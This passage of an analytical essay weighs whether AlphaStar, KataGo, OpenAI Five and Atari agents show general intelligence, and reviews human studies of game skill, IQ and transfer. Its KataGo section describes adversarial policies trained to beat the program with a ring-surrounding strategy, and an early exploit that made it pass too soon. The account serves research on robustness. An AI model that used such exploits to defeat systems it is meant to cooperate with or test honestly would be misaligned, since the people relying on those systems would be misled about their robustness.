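The gap was probably larger for the Grandmaster version. Vinyals and colleagues don't give its experience in years, but they report that each agent trained for 44 days, processing about 50,000 steps a second and using each step twice. In play, AlphaStar's observations were 0.37 seconds apart on average. If each training step covered the same amount of time, each agent played roughly 1,100 years of StarCraft, more than 400 times the professional's practice.

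The human games that AlphaStar copied contained only about 18 years of play, but copying them was enough for it to rank above 84% of players. Most of its practice went into improving from good to excellent.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in one respect. A human beginner already knows what a wall is for and why an army shouldn't fight in a narrow passage, and learns by watching others and thinking about the game away from the keyboard. AlphaStar had to learn all of this from recorded games and its own results. Chollet's measure would count the human's advantage as prior knowledge, but AlphaStar would still come out as a very inefficient learner. Its mistakes also suggest that all this practice had not taught it some things a beginner already knows.

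### Building placement, scouting and causal reasoning

Players worked out which Battle.net accounts belonged to AlphaStar and published its games. Korzekwa mentions agents that blocked themselves into their own base with buildings, or kept up a failing strategy. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, the 2019 LessWrong post, describes a game in which AlphaStar, playing Terran, trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can fly out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead, then started to rebuild it on the same spot before the units had got out. Readers traced the recording to a version from halfway through training, so the final agents may have been less clumsy.

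Another reader described a subtler error in how AlphaStar defended its base. Good Terran players wall off the entrance with supply depots, which can sink into the ground to let friendly units pass and rise again to keep enemies out. AlphaStar built depots at the entrance and raised them when attacked, but it had left a gap, so the enemy was already inside by the time they went up. It seemed to have learned that these actions go with winning, but not what the wall was for.

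One post blamed AlphaStar's errors in placing buildings on its lack of causal reasoning. The layout of the whole base matters a great deal, but the position of any single building has little effect on the result of a game, so training on wins and losses gives only a very faint signal about each one. A person can work out in advance what a gap between buildings will allow an enemy to do.

The post makes a similar complaint about scouting, that AlphaStar executes a few solid plans very well but rarely changes them in response to what it has seen. One commenter said that AlphaStar scouted only for approaching armies, then withdrew the claim after hearing Vinyals and TLO discuss games in which it had looked for particular buildings. AlphaStar did scout, but less well than it did other things.

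The author also argued that Zerg needs this reactive style more than the other races, so AlphaStar's Zerg agents had settled for early attacks. AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss agents would then be weaker against human Zerg players, because they had never practised against a good Zerg opponent. The published results only partly support this. Zerg was AlphaStar's worst race, and its Terran agent had its lowest rating against Zerg. But its Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games against Zerg and had a slightly higher rating against Zerg than against Protoss. Both the Terran and Protoss results are weak evidence because they come from so few games.

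The most substantial reply came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the commenter who thought that training could eventually find causal reasoning. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go at a professional level even without its usual search, including in positions that never came up in training, and asked what distinguishes that ability from real reasoning about consequences. Another commenter answered that the network had learned from the results of a search that did look ahead at moves and replies, whereas AlphaStar had no search to learn from. Christiano thought that the search made learning perhaps ten times faster but did not change what could be learned. He considered the network's size more important, and guessed that matching a human might take a trillion to a quadrillion parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million.

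We can't tell from AlphaStar's mistakes alone whether it is incapable of causal reasoning. A network that was too small, or that had too little practice at a skill with a weak training signal, would make the same errors. Errors that persisted while the rest of its play improved would be stronger evidence of such an incapacity.

### The series against Serral

A later match gave some evidence of this kind. The post had accused DeepMind of giving up on beating the very best players while making it look like a victory. Soon afterwards, a newer AlphaStar won four of five games against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, and the author then wrote that the accusation had been wrong.

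The writer still stood by the rest of the analysis. AlphaStar played Protoss, its best race, in three of the five games and won all three with an excellent economy and superb control of its units. Even so, it left gaps between its buildings through which Zerg units could reach its workers. In the game it lost, as Terran, it kept making units meant to stop an early attack long after Serral had moved on to stronger ones. Two of its four wins were very close.

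So AlphaStar had improved at what it already did well but was still weak in building placement and late-game strategy. This slightly favours the author's view, though a few months of development is a short test of Christiano's. The 4–1 score is also weaker evidence of overall strength than it looks, because Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment. According to one commenter, another player at the same event won seven of ten games against AlphaStar and had largely worked out how to beat it by the end.

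Some of AlphaStar's apparent inventions also look less impressive now. DeepMind had presented AlphaStar's habit of building more workers than usual as a strategy discovered in training. The extra workers made up for losses to raids, and many players wondered whether professionals should copy the idea. Nearly two years and about 1,000 top-level Korean games later, a commenter had not found one professional who built extra workers to offset raids.

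A 2020 comparison of AlphaStar and GPT-3 found the same strengths in both but nothing like a causal model in either. Its author doubted that any article about the state of AI would stay timely for another year.

### What the win supports

AlphaStar's design is enough to reject the claim that the system was generally intelligent, since each network could play only one race of one game. To test whether it was general within StarCraft, Vinyals and colleagues trained separate agents outside the league to play 17 strategies, such as an early attack with cannons. The main agents became steadily better at beating them, so they had learned more than responses to particular opponents. But the gaps the main agents left in their walls show that this flexibility had limits.

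The evidence that AlphaStar's method is general is mixed. Vinyals and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning algorithm would work in any environment that provides rewards, and the league in any game with several players. Parts of the network were also general. Adding a transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, raised the imitation network's win rate against the game's "elite" computer opponent from 36% to 71%. But Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that imitation works only where many human demonstrations exist, and that choosing what to put in the strategy summaries took knowledge of StarCraft. The ablations show that AlphaStar's strength depended heavily on both imitation and the summaries. Its success is therefore good evidence that the method would work on other tasks that have a fast simulator and plenty of human examples, but much weaker evidence about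 tasks that lack either.

Korzekwa concludes that either AI can now plan for the long term and balance competing priorities, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities do not, at least at a high level. AlphaStar's record suggests that both are partly true. It managed an economy and an army together for a whole game far better than any earlier program had, but it also reached Grandmaster despite leaving gaps in its walls that a careful beginner would have closed. One commenter on the LessWrong post took its argument as a sign that AGI was close, since the post named only one missing idea, causal reasoning. But nobody knew in 2019 whether other ideas were missing too, so AlphaStar's success could not show how close AI was to general intelligence.

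Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, has since described AlphaStar as an early, narrowly focused system. In a company podcast covered in The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift*, he said that if he had seen the models of late 2024 five years earlier, he would have thought they came "from a future where AGI basically either has happened" or was very close. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports a similar remark from May 2026 on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, that he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years ago, though they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

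AlphaStar reached its Grandmaster rating in 2019, seven years before that interview. A model that could do many different things would have impressed Vinyals then, but AlphaStar could not do that. He also said in the interview that language models are short of data in a way that game-playing programs never were. Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, summarises him as caring more about whether a model can learn new rules and adapt to new surroundings than about its score on any one task.

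## Experiments that change the game or the opponent

Human opponents discovered AlphaStar's weaknesses, such as the gaps in its walls, during ordinary matches. Researchers can also look for weaknesses deliberately, by changing a game after training and measuring the effect on the score. If a player knows why its moves work, a change that leaves those reasons intact should do little harm, just as a good tennis player can still play after the court is repainted. A program that has only learned which moves tend to go with winning may fail, because it may have relied on a cue that the change removed. The test is fair only if people can cope with the same change, and not every experimenter has checked this.

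### Altered Atari games

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (*Schema Networks*, 2017) trained A3C, a standard reinforcement learning program, on the ordinary game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. When they moved the paddle up a few pixels, A3C averaged 11.1 points, even with extra information about where the objects were. Their own program scored 41.4. It learns small rules of cause and effect, then works backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

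They also trained both programs on a version in which some colours of brick earned a point and others lost one, with the colours scattered at random. For the test, they put all the bad bricks on one side. A player that had learned that the colours mattered would aim for the other side. The Schema Network did so and averaged 5.8 points, while A3C favoured neither side and averaged 1.6.

These results are weaker than they look. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell how far its score fell on the variations. They wrote that humans have no trouble with the variations, but they did not test any.

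Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, filled both gaps. Their agents had trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, which is about 39 days of continuous play and a thousand times as much as A3C had. Their software, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting values in its memory as it runs. Most of the changes made the games easier, so that a harder task could not explain a lower score.

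In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out where the ball is from that paddle. The researchers removed this cue, while keeping the ball visible, by making the paddle stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. For the human comparison, about 130 people each played one game. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The table gives scores before and after the change for people and for three reinforcement learning methods.

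| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars on the road stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
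| Star Gunner: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

Blüml and colleagues compared games with such different scores by subtracting the score from random play and expressing the change as a share of the original margin. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN therefore fell from 39.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 86%, while people rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%.

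People improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. They did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, perhaps because they were tired or had learned a safe route through the original maze. Extra practice may explain some of their gains, since they were beginners who were still losing badly at Pong, and they always played the altered version last. But practice can't explain why agents that had crossed a road through moving traffic hundreds of times could not cross it when the cars were stopped.

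Not every agent collapsed. IMPALA still won at Pong, and its average over all the altered games stayed above the level of expert humans, though it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Giving an agent masks of the objects instead of the raw picture also helped. When the researchers turned the agent's boxer red in a boxing game, PPO's score dropped from 99 to −1, but a version that received masks only dropped from 94 to 80. That version also won the altered Pong by 12 points. It still scored nothing in Freeway once the cars had stopped, so recognising objects was only part of the problem.

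### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

A defender of these agents can reply that reinforcement learning should only be expected to produce good play in situations like those in training. In the original Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle followed the ball, so an agent had no reason to distinguish the two. Experiments with Go largely avoid this objection because they keep the rules the same and change only the opponent.

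In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained an "adversary" against a frozen copy of KataGo, much as AlphaStar's main exploiters trained against its main agents. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. An early version won by getting KataGo to pass too soon under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked that trick and trained again.

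The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would beat those amateurs, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

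In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary starts a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a game in which this took more than 100 moves and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

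A person can also use the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy. People have since used it against several other leading programs.

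### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested an explanation in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network passes information mainly between neighbouring points, so it may have learned to count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. Wu estimated that this shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases. It could fail on a ring, where a total can travel back to where it started, but rings are so rare in self-play that training would have done little to correct the error.

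From December 2022, Wu's team started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move.

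Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and two others. Against the KataGo network of December 2023, which had seen many more rings, a newly trained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Another adversary found a different weakness, where KataGo gives up two stones even though a rule against repeating positions stops it from capturing one back. Wu explained in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, that the same shape is harmless in nearly all real games. The network's predictions stayed the same even when he changed the rule that made the shape dangerous.

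For their second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final network beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network, won 81% of games when the network examined 512 positions per move, and 4% when it examined 4,096.

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion about neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. It reached roughly the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an adversary that also made rings, so the shortcut can't depend on KataGo's type of network. The researchers think self-play is a likelier cause, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions.

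So retraining worked well against any fixed attack and made new attacks harder to develop, but it never taught the network a rule that covered all ring-shaped groups. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but he calls the underlying issue "still unsolved". He adds that ring-shaped groups also fool people at first, but that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

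### OpenAI Five's public matches

Dota 2 is a real-time strategy game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one "hero". In April 2019 OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this win did not prove a broad understanding of the game. They had therefore opened the program to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently.

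OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its human opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play began, but it still won about 99% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams won the 42 games it lost, so 13 of those wins were repeat wins. That suggests some teams had found a weakness they could exploit again, though a strong team might also win twice by playing well.

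The public matches were a much weaker test than the one KataGo faced. On average, each team played OpenAI Five just over twice, which left little time to find a weakness and practise exploiting it. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals had used it, before an adversary found the weakness involving rings. Since so many people missed that weakness, four days of matches are poor evidence that OpenAI Five had no serious ones.

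OpenAI had also tried to prevent such weaknesses by randomly varying the heroes and their equipment in training. But training covered only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the program's opponents had to choose from the same 17. When the game's publisher released a new version with different rules, the team adapted the existing network and trained it further instead of starting again. They did this as late as eight days before the match against the champions. Much of what the network had learned was therefore still useful after the rules changed, provided that it received further training.

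### Chess with unfamiliar positions and rules

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, so a good move may come from memory. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, on common positions, less familiar ones and positions designed to break known patterns. The chess program Stockfish measures how much worse each move is than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn.

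With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 followed a known opening in one common position but proposed illegal moves in two less familiar ones, ignoring a check to its king in the second. With more reasoning, it found an excellent move in the first of these two positions and a legal way out of check in the second. The move out of check was still almost ten pawns (992 centipawns) worse than the best one, and a program that picked moves at random had chosen it too. Single positions don't prove much, since the random program also matched Stockfish's choice in the common position. But these show that a model can follow the rules when it works through a position and still break them when it answers quickly.

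*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a transformer trained only on standard chess on variants of the game. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. In Horde, White has only pawns, and Black has to capture them all. The model nearly always chose legal moves, even in positions very unlike its training games, and it adapted its strategy to some extent. Programs that search ahead still played better. This result is milder than the collapses in Atari, and it counts against the idea that a network trained on one game always fails when the game changes.

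### How much a failure proves

People also fail when a change disrupts their habits. A fast typist slows down sharply if somebody rearranges the keys, but still knows how to spell. The typist is distinguished by how quickly they recover, but most of these experiments could not measure recovery because the researchers froze the network before the test. In Chollet's terms, they tested a skill program, not the system that produced it. The attempts to repair KataGo are more informative about the method claim because they allowed more training. They suggest that KataGo's training takes far more examples than a person needs to learn about rings.

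The strength of the evidence also depends on how hard researchers searched for the failure. Blüml and colleagues chose changes that most people would hardly notice or would welcome, so the agents' collapse is strong evidence that they had not learned the games as people do. Wang and colleagues used more than 2,000 days of processing time to find KataGo's weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a search would find a weakness in every narrow system and in 80% of broad ones. Finding one would then favour narrowness by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Nobody can run the same search on a person, because people remember earlier games and can't be copied. We therefore don't know how many such weaknesses a Go professional has.

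The kind of weakness KataGo has is better evidence than the fact that it has one. Beginners can see that KataGo's ring is in danger, so KataGo had not learned the idea that people use to judge surrounded groups. But this does not show that KataGo had learned nothing general about Go, since it beats professionals in positions new to both players, which it could not do from memory. Similarly, optical illusions make people misjudge the lengths of lines, but human vision still works in almost any surroundings.

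Altering a game can show how well a system's skill carries over to that kind of change. Failure at the altered game does not show that the system has no general ability, because it might cope with other changes or learn quickly if allowed to practise. Success at every version of Pong would not support the claim that the system is generally intelligent either, because the system would have been tested on only one game.

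## Human players: game skill, intelligence tests and transfer

People took skill at chess as a sign of intelligence long before machines could play it. If that skill comes from some broader ability, as Chollet argues, good players should also do better than other people on tests unrelated to the game. Psychologists have found that they do, but the relationship between skill at any single game and test scores is much weaker than the reputation of chess champions would suggest.

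### Chess skill and test scores

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies of 1,779 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two. The correlation was nearly the same for fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. Squaring it shows that each of these abilities shares only about 6% of its variation with chess skill.

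A chess player whose skill is two standard deviations above average is better than about 98% of the group. With a correlation of 0.24, our best guess is that this player's mental ability is 0.48 standard deviations above the group's average, or about 7 IQ points. If both measures follow a bell curve, the player has a 69% chance of being above the group's average in mental ability, compared with 50% if we knew nothing about their chess. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.2, which is weak evidence of above-average ability.

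The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 among unranked players (10% of the variation) but 0.14 among players with an official ranking (2%). This drop is consistent with the argument of Anders Ericsson, a psychologist known for his research on practice, that experts acquire mental mechanisms that gradually get around the need for general ability.

But a correlation also shrinks when the people in a sample are too similar, which statisticians call restriction of range. Height is a great help in basketball, yet among professionals it is a poor guide to who scores most, because nearly all of them are tall. The ranked chess players had ratings with an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. The usual correction multiplies the spread by k = 200/148, or 1.35, and gives

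rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²) = (0.14 × 1.35) / √(1 − 0.14² + 0.14² × 1.35²) ≈ 0.19

The full spread would have to be about 350 points to raise the correlation to 0.32, so restriction of range probably explains only some of the gap. Burgoyne and colleagues also warn that the two groups differed in other ways. The unranked players were mostly young and nearly all took a chess test, whereas the ranked players had earned their ratings in tournaments.

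Selecting only strong players can even reverse the correlation between intelligence and skill. In *Does Chess Need Intelligence?* (2007), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that among the strongest children they tested, those with higher IQs tended to be weaker players (r = −0.51). They also practised less. A child can get into an elite group through ability, practice or both, so within the group those who have less of one tend to have more of the other. Similarly, a correlation measured only among StarCraft Grandmasters could be close to zero even if intelligence had helped all of them reach that rank.

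### League of Legends and professional players

League of Legends is a team game much like Dota 2. In *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence*, Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues (2017) gave 56 experienced players a standard reasoning test based on visual patterns and compared their scores with their official ranks. The correlation was 0.44, which means rank accounted for about 19% of the variation in scores. A player ranked two standard deviations above average would therefore have about an 84% chance of above-average reasoning, a likelihood ratio of about 5.

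With so few players, the estimate is imprecise. The true correlation could plausibly be between 0.24 and 0.60, which would explain between 6% and 36% of the variation. The estimate also rests on a single reasoning test. Kokkinakis and colleagues gave the same players three tests of working memory, which is closely related to fluid intelligence, and these correlated with rank at only 0.26, 0.12 and 0.03. However, a player's results depend partly on four teammates, and this noise will have made all the correlations lower than they would be in a one-against-one game.

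Kokkinakis and colleagues also compared age groups in much larger datasets. In League of Legends (17,861 players) and Dota 2 (286), players performed best between 22 and 27, about the age at which raw scores on reasoning tests peak. In two shooting games, which depend more on fast reactions, players under 22 did at least as well as those in their mid-twenties. The similar timing suggests a link with fluid intelligence, but many other things change between 15 and 30. The decline in League of Legends was also slight, with players aged 28 to 40 only 0.17 standard deviations behind those in the peak age group.

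AlphaStar's opponents included professionals, so research on top players is relevant. *Cognitive expertise in esport experts* (Miao, He and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 studies in which 1,085 professionals, other highly ranked players and amateurs took tests of mental ability. On average, the experts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, so a typical expert did better than about 64% of the amateurs. Their advantage was largest in spatial tasks, where a typical expert did better than 79% of amateurs. These tasks are close to what players practise in the games, such as keeping track of where things are. In problem solving, the experts' advantage was only 0.19 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

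Even the spatial advantage is not consistent. Lu, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *The relationship between esports and cognitive function*, describe a study in which 14 professional players of the shooting game Overwatch did better than the norm on sustained attention and visual memory but slightly worse on spatial working memory. In another study, of 55 Korean professionals, the 12 who played in most of the season's matches needed about a quarter less time on a planning puzzle than the others. Lu and colleagues found only nine studies that met their criteria, and most of these studies tested players at a single point in time. Such studies can't show whether the players gained these abilities from the game or already had them.

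### Why many games measure intelligence better than one

The highest correlations come from studies that used many games at once. Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues had 188 students play twelve video games and take eleven intelligence tests (*Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence (g)*, 2015). They estimated one underlying factor for the games and another for the tests, and the two correlated at 0.93. Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues repeated the study with 134 students and ten games of different kinds, and found a correlation of 0.79 (*Intelligence and video games*, 2019).

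These figures are not comparable with the 0.44 for League of Legends. A factor is an estimate of what all the games have in common, so 0.79 is not the correlation for any score a player actually got. In the 2019 study, correlations between single games and a test of abstract reasoning ranged from 0.19 to 0.60. The puzzle game Hook had the highest, and the shooting game Splatoon had a correlation of 0.41.

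A simple total of several scores has much the same advantage. Suppose that every game correlates with g at 0.5 and that the games have nothing else in common. Any two games then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If g and each score have a variance of 1, the total of twelve games has a covariance with g of 12 × 0.5, or 6, and a variance of 12 + (12 × 11 × 0.25), or 45. Its correlation with g is 6/√45, or about 0.89. A player may do well in one game because of quick fingers and in another because of a good memory for maps, but these advantages tend to average out over twelve games, while g contributes to all of them. The arithmetic is the same whether g is a single ability or only a summary of several.

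The result depends heavily on the games having nothing in common except g. Suppose they all also depend, just as strongly, on a gaming skill unrelated to g, such as dexterity with a controller. Each game still correlates with g at 0.5, but adding more games now raises the correlation between the total score and g much less.

| Number of games | Only g in common | g and a gaming skill in common |
|---|---|---|
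| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The variety of games therefore matters as much as the number. Fifty shooting games may measure intelligence less well than four games that have little in common.

The choice of games also affected the results. Most of those in the 2015 study were "brain games", which look so much like intelligence tests that Quiroga and colleagues later conceded that the high correlation "may not be very surprising". In *The Measurement of Intelligence in the XXI Century using Video Games*, Quiroga, Román and colleagues (2016) found that more intelligent players finished Professor Layton and the Curious Village sooner, but that game is mostly a series of puzzles.

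The 2019 games were more varied, but the researchers still looked for games that were moderately complex, changed a good deal from one level to the next and had no trick that a player could carry over to later levels. In such games, practice can't easily replace reasoning. More than 90% of the students were also unfamiliar with the games, so their scores reflected how well they coped with something new. Serious StarCraft players, by contrast, repeat the same openings on the same maps thousands of times. The 0.79 correlation is therefore good evidence that a varied set of new games can measure intelligence in people, but it doesn't show that a high rating at one familiar game can.

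Other researchers have found much weaker relationships. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018) combined 310 correlations between video game skill and mental ability in *Video Game Training Does Not Enhance Cognitive Ability* and found a small effect overall. Quiroga and colleagues think some low correlations in this field result from poor measurement. They point out, for example, that hours of play reflect how much people like games, not how good they are at them.

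### Learning and practice

*Space Fortress as an IQ Test?* (Rabbitt, Banerji and Szymanski, 1989) compared intelligence test scores with progress at Space Fortress, an arcade-style game that psychologists had designed for research. People with higher test scores learned the game faster. The correlation between test and game scores rose from 0.28 at the start to 0.68 with practice, so the share of the variation in game scores that test scores accounted for rose from 8% to 46%. A first attempt probably depends a good deal on whether someone has played similar games before, whereas scores after practice depend more on how much each person has learned.

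Differences in practice may explain why this result seems to contradict the chess results, where the correlation was lower among more experienced players. The people in the Space Fortress experiment all practised under the same conditions, so differences in their skill were mostly differences in learning. But one ranked chess player may have practised for thousands of hours more than another. With gaps that large, a slow learner can overtake a fast one by practising more, so ratings are a poor guide to how quickly players learn. Chollet makes the same point about machines when he divides skill by the experience needed to reach it.

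Not every cognitive test predicts how well people learn a game. *Psychophysiological, but Not Behavioral, Indicator of Working Memory Capacity Predicts Video Game Proficiency* (2021) reports a Warsaw experiment in which people trained on StarCraft II for 30 hours over four weeks. A physiological measure of working memory predicted how good they became, but their scores on the memory task itself did not. The task only required them to notice whether one coloured square in a group had changed, so it probably measured much less of what helps people learn than a full intelligence test does.

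### Whether game practice improves other abilities

Skill at a game could correlate with intelligence because people with more general ability learn games faster, or because playing games increases general ability. In the second case, training people on a game should also make them better at tasks unlike the one they practised, an effect called far transfer.

Chess teachers have often claimed that learning chess improves other skills. *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies and found that children who had chess lessons improved in these skills by about a third of a standard deviation more than other children. But most of the studies compared chess with ordinary lessons rather than another new and enjoyable activity, so the children may have benefited from the novelty or the extra attention. *Does Far Transfer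 Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) found that better-designed studies showed smaller benefits, with effects close to zero when the control group also did something new.

A large trial in England supports the sceptical view. Jerrim and colleagues randomly assigned 100 primary schools to have chess lessons or not (*Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?*, 2018). A year after the lessons ended, the children who had learned chess were no better at mathematics than the others.

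The evidence on video games is similar. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet found that training on them had little or no effect on mental ability. Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, mention an earlier study in which expert Tetris players were unusually good at mentally rotating shapes, but only shapes that looked like Tetris pieces. In 2016 Lumos Labs, which sells brain-training games, had to pay $2 million over unsupported claims that its games helped with daily life.

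Some reviewers are more positive. *Health Benefits of Video Games in Adolescents and Young Adults*, a 2026 review, suggests that strategy games may improve flexibility, working memory and sustained attention. Klaffehn et al. (2018) note that reviews of training experiments have reported small to medium benefits for several kinds of mental control, though not for the drop in performance when people switch between tasks. But many of the favourable findings come from comparing players with non-players. *More than gaming* attributes the greater mental flexibility of people who play shooting games to playing them, but people who are already flexible may be more likely to take up such games and stay with them.

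Random assignment deals with this problem, and one experiment used it with StarCraft. In *Real-Time Strategy Game Training* (2013), Glass, Maddox and Love recruited 72 female students who seldom played video games. Some played StarCraft for 40 hours, and the rest spent the same time on The Sims, in which players manage a household. One StarCraft group fought a single enemy base from a single base of their own, while another had to manage two bases against two. The software made the opponent stronger after each of the player's wins and weaker after each loss, so both StarCraft groups won about 43% of their games.

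Before and after the training, the students took five tests of cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch and coordinate attention) and four tests of other abilities. Glass and colleagues had published this grouping before they collected any data. They combined the results into Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results would be with and without an improvement. The Bayes factor was about 41 in favour of StarCraft over The Sims for flexibility, and 0.02, or 50 to 1 against any benefit, for the other tests. Most of the gain came from the students with two bases, whose Bayes factor was 6.8, compared with 1.2 for those with one.

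This is the best evidence that playing StarCraft can improve other abilities, but it has weaknesses. Most of the effect came from two of the five flexibility tests, with gains of about half a standard deviation, compared with 0.13 to 0.20 on the other three. On one of those two tests, the students who played with two bases began with lower scores than the Sims players (0.67 against 0.91) but finished with higher ones (1.23 against 0.94). Some of that improvement may have been a return to their normal level after a poor first test. The direct comparison between playing with one base and playing with two found no strong evidence of a difference.

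Other experiments with strategy games have had mixed results. Glass and colleagues cite one in which 23.5 hours of play improved mental control in older adults, though the comparison group played no game, and another in which the same amount of play did not benefit younger adults. Later StarCraft II experiments have not repeated the test of flexibility. *Association between real-time strategy video game learning outcomes and pre-training brain white matter structure* (2022), for example, examines whether people's brain differences before training are related to how well they learn.

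Even if the 2013 result is correct, the benefit was limited. StarCraft players constantly switch their attention between places and tasks, so a test of switching attention is fairly similar to the game. The training did not improve performance on the unrelated tests, and the experiment did not include a test of reasoning. Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of Skill from a Computer Game Trainer to Flight*, similarly found that Israeli Air Force cadets flew better after practising Space Fortress, which makes players divide their attention much as pilots must.

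The evidence therefore favours the view that general ability helps people learn games over the view that playing games creates general ability. People who become good at StarCraft mostly learn skills specific to that game, and the abilities that make them good at other things were largely present before they started playing.

### How players adapt when StarCraft changes

Skill can transfer well between versions of the same game. Thompson and colleagues collected more than 80,000 recorded StarCraft II games from 107 players. They measured how quickly each player acted after moving the view to a new part of the map, a good predictor of skill, and converted this speed to a score from 1 (the lowest league) to 8 (professional).

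In March 2013 the game's developer released an expansion, Heart of the Swarm, which added seven units and made many old strategies less effective. Thompson and colleagues found no detectable loss of performance among the 32 players with enough games on both sides of the change. They also found that 18 players who sometimes chose a race other than their usual one performed about 0.26 of a league worse when they switched, roughly what a player gains from 200 games of practice. More experienced players seemed to lose slightly less, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers counted only one-against-one games as experience.

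AlphaStar, by contrast, needed a separate network for each race. A person who knows that a larger economy supports a larger army, or that attacking uphill is dangerous, can use that knowledge with any race. But Thompson and colleagues measured speed, not wins. A player who moves quickly around the screen with one race will probably do so with another, even while making bad decisions with unfamiliar units. The loss in playing strength may therefore have been much larger than a quarter of a league.

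Transfer from the original StarCraft to StarCraft II was harder to find, even though the two games have the same races and many of the same ideas. Among 93 players, years of experience with the first game had a correlation of only 0.16 with early performance at the second, which could easily be due to chance. Years are a crude measure, though, since someone who played twice a month for five years would count as more experienced than someone who played daily for two.

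### Why the human correlations may not apply to machines

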